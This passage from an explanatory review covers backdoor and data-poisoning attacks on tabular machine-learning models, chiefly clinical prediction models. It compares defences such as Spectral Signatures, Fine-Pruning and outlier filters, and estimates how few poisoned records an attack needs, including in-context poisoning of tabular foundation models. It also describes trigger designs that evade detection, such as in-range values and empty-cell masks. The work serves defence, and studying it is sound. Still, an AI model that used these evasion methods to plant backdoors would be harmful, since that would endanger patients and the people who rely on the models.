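Limiting altered values to the observed range does little to hinder the attack, because values at the ends of the range work almost as well as values beyond it. Restricting the attacker to common values hinders it more. Under that restriction, the attack averaged only 90 percent success in one combination of model and dataset, even with 3 percent of the records poisoned.

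The most effective defence tested was Spectral Signatures, which looks for training records that produce unusual activity inside the model. It clearly separated the poisoned records in most tests, but not for common-value triggers in the physics data. It mostly failed when the attacker instead chose values common among records with the desired outcome.

Two other defences had practical problems. Fine-Pruning removes parts of the network and then retrains it on clean records. It cut the attack's success from 99.7 to 4.2 percent and accuracy from 95.4 to 92.1 percent, but only after removing half of the neurons in the layers it targeted. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop removing neurons. The other defence tries many values in each column and looks for any that forces one prediction. That raised false alarms, because in a table a single important value can legitimately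 decide the outcome. For example, the search might well flag very low blood pressure because it predicts death.

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) describe a newer attack that stays within the observed ranges and can also alter categories. They report success rates above 90 percent in most tests with 1 percent of the records poisoned. They also gave poisoned data to Google's automated model-building service. The backdoor worked at least 97 percent of the time, and the service gave no warning.

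In their tests of outlier filters on census data, an isolation forest flagged 520 of 26,048 records, none of which was among the 520 poisoned ones. Random flagging would have found about ten. This is probably because the attack tends to use values close to the most common ones, so the poisoned records look more ordinary than the real ones. Another filter, DBSCAN, caught 18 percent of the poisoned records but also flagged 56 percent of the real ones. The statisticians who planted fake patients in clinical trials had more success by looking for records that were suspiciously average, and a similar check might work here.

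Tajalli and colleagues note that researchers have no accepted measure of how noticeable a change to a table is. They suggest that such a measure should cover both the individual values and the relations between them, and that assessing the relations may need a specialist in each field. The missing-value trigger suggests that the measure should also cover the pattern of empty cells.

### How many false records an attacker needs

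Abtahi and colleagues base their figure of 100 to 500 poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset, on models that were not built for tabular data. Their scenario closest to tabular data is an organ allocation system trained on historical records. They rate their confidence in that scenario as low and describe its basis as "extrapolated; unvalidated".

The figures vary much more across studies of tables. Those for the two intensive care studies are upper limits, calculated from all 21,139 patients, assuming both studies used the same patients.

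| Study | Trigger | False records | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiter and colleagues, forest data | One value out of range | 37 of about 370,000 | Close to 100% |
| Joe, Park and colleagues | Pattern of empty cells | At most 85 | 98% |
| Joe, Mehra and colleagues | Vital signs | At most 634 | 98% |
| Tajalli and colleagues, census data | Optimised values in range | 520 of 26,048 | 93–99.6% |
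| Same census data, older attack | Three common values | 520 of 26,048 | 2–19% |

The last two rows have the same number of false records in the same dataset, yet one attack nearly always worked and the other nearly always failed, so the number alone doesn't determine the outcome. The range of 100 to 500 can also overstate how many false records an attack needs, since 37 were enough.

Abtahi and colleagues explain their claim by counting exposures. Three to five training passes over the data expose the model to 250 false samples 750 to 1,250 times in total, whatever else the dataset contains. But they also expose it to each real record three to five times, which matters if some real records carry the same pattern.

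A simple calculation shows when the size of the dataset helps. Suppose an attacker adds $m$ false records to $n$ real ones. A fraction $q$ of the real records carry the trigger pattern by chance, all with the opposite outcome. A model that learns only from frequencies will give a record with the trigger the attacker's outcome with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+qn}$$

If no real patient has the pattern, $q$ is zero and the probability is 100 percent for a dataset of any size. This happens when the pattern is a value outside the observed range or a unique mask. If 1 percent of real patients have the pattern, adding 250 false records gives a probability of 56 percent in a dataset with 20,000 real records, but 2.4 percent in one with a million. A large dataset therefore protects a model best when plausibility limits force the attacker to use patterns that real patients often have.

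Real models are more complicated. The three common values in the older attack never occurred together in the clean records that Pleiter and colleagues checked, so $q$ was zero for the combination. The attack still needed more false records, probably because each value was common by itself and the model had to learn that only the combination mattered. The choice of column also matters, and in some of their tests a trigger in the worst column needed at least twenty times as many false records as one in the best column.

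An attacker may need even fewer records against tabular foundation models, which read past records as context. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) altered 10 of 2,000 context records about network traffic, and the trigger then worked 96 to 100 percent of the time. The trigger's values were ten standard deviations above the average, so even a loose range limit would probably have caught them. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack without a trigger, in which adding one record changed some predictions. On banknote data, that record supplied 64 percent of the model's vote when the prediction changed and 29 percent when it did not.

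### Checking empty cells, sources and other models

A hospital can monitor missing values in much the same way as the values themselves. Besides counting identical masks, it can write consistency rules for them. For example, a blood pressure cuff produces systolic and diastolic readings together, so a record with only one of them is worth checking. The hospital can also compare how often each ward records each variable from month to month, though this check will raise false alarms when new equipment or a busy winter changes the pattern. An attacker could avoid producing identical masks by varying the mask from record to record, but a less constant trigger would probably be harder for the model to learn.

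Provenance, a reliable history of where each entry came from, addresses the gap more directly. If the record contains a blood pressure that the monitor never sent, somebody added it. If the record lacks a reading that the monitor did send, somebody may have deleted it, or the connection may have failed. The hospital can also compare the outcome in each training record with its discharge and death records. That would expose the false outcomes in both intensive care studies, because the discharge records would show that patients labelled as dying in hospital had gone home.

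Checking outcomes is not enough, because Pleiter and colleagues also planted triggers in records that kept their correct labels. On the forest data, the attack on one model required 121 such records, compared with 37 when the labels were changed. Nassiri and colleagues tested a more restricted attacker, who could choose which genuine, correctly labelled records the model read but could not alter them. Filling a fifth of the context with records that closely resembled the opposite class did no systematic harm. They tried only one way of choosing records, but the result suggests that a hospital gains a lot by ensuring that both values and labels are genuine.

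These checks work better before hospitals pool their data. Abtahi and colleagues describe a case where one of 50 hospitals contributes 250 poisoned samples alongside 20,000 clean ones. The poisoned samples make up 0.025 percent of the pooled data, a share the researchers call invisible to statistical detection. They make up 1.2 percent of that hospital's contribution, about fifty times their share of the pooled data.

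Privacy law slows such work. US and European rules allow hospitals to analyse records for security purposes, but require them to document their reasons and set up formal procedures. According to Abtahi and colleagues, most institutions avoid large searches for anomalies across identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

They also propose a system called MEDLEY, which runs several different models and asks staff to investigate when the models disagree in unusual ways, such as about one group of patients. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it for this purpose. They expect models with different designs and data to have different weaknesses, but the data probably matter more than the design. The trigger in the vital signs worked on three kinds of model. Tajalli and colleagues designed a trigger using one neural network, and it also worked on an XGBoost model trained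 on the same poisoned table. If all the models learn from the same false records, they may all give the same wrong answer.

An older version of the model is a better comparison if its training data predate the attack. For a trigger made of empty cells, a hospital could also compare a model that uses the mask with one that doesn't. The trigger should change the first model's prediction far more than the second's. Their predictions would also differ for some ordinary patients, because the choice of measurements carries real information. The hospital would first have to learn how often they differ for those patients.
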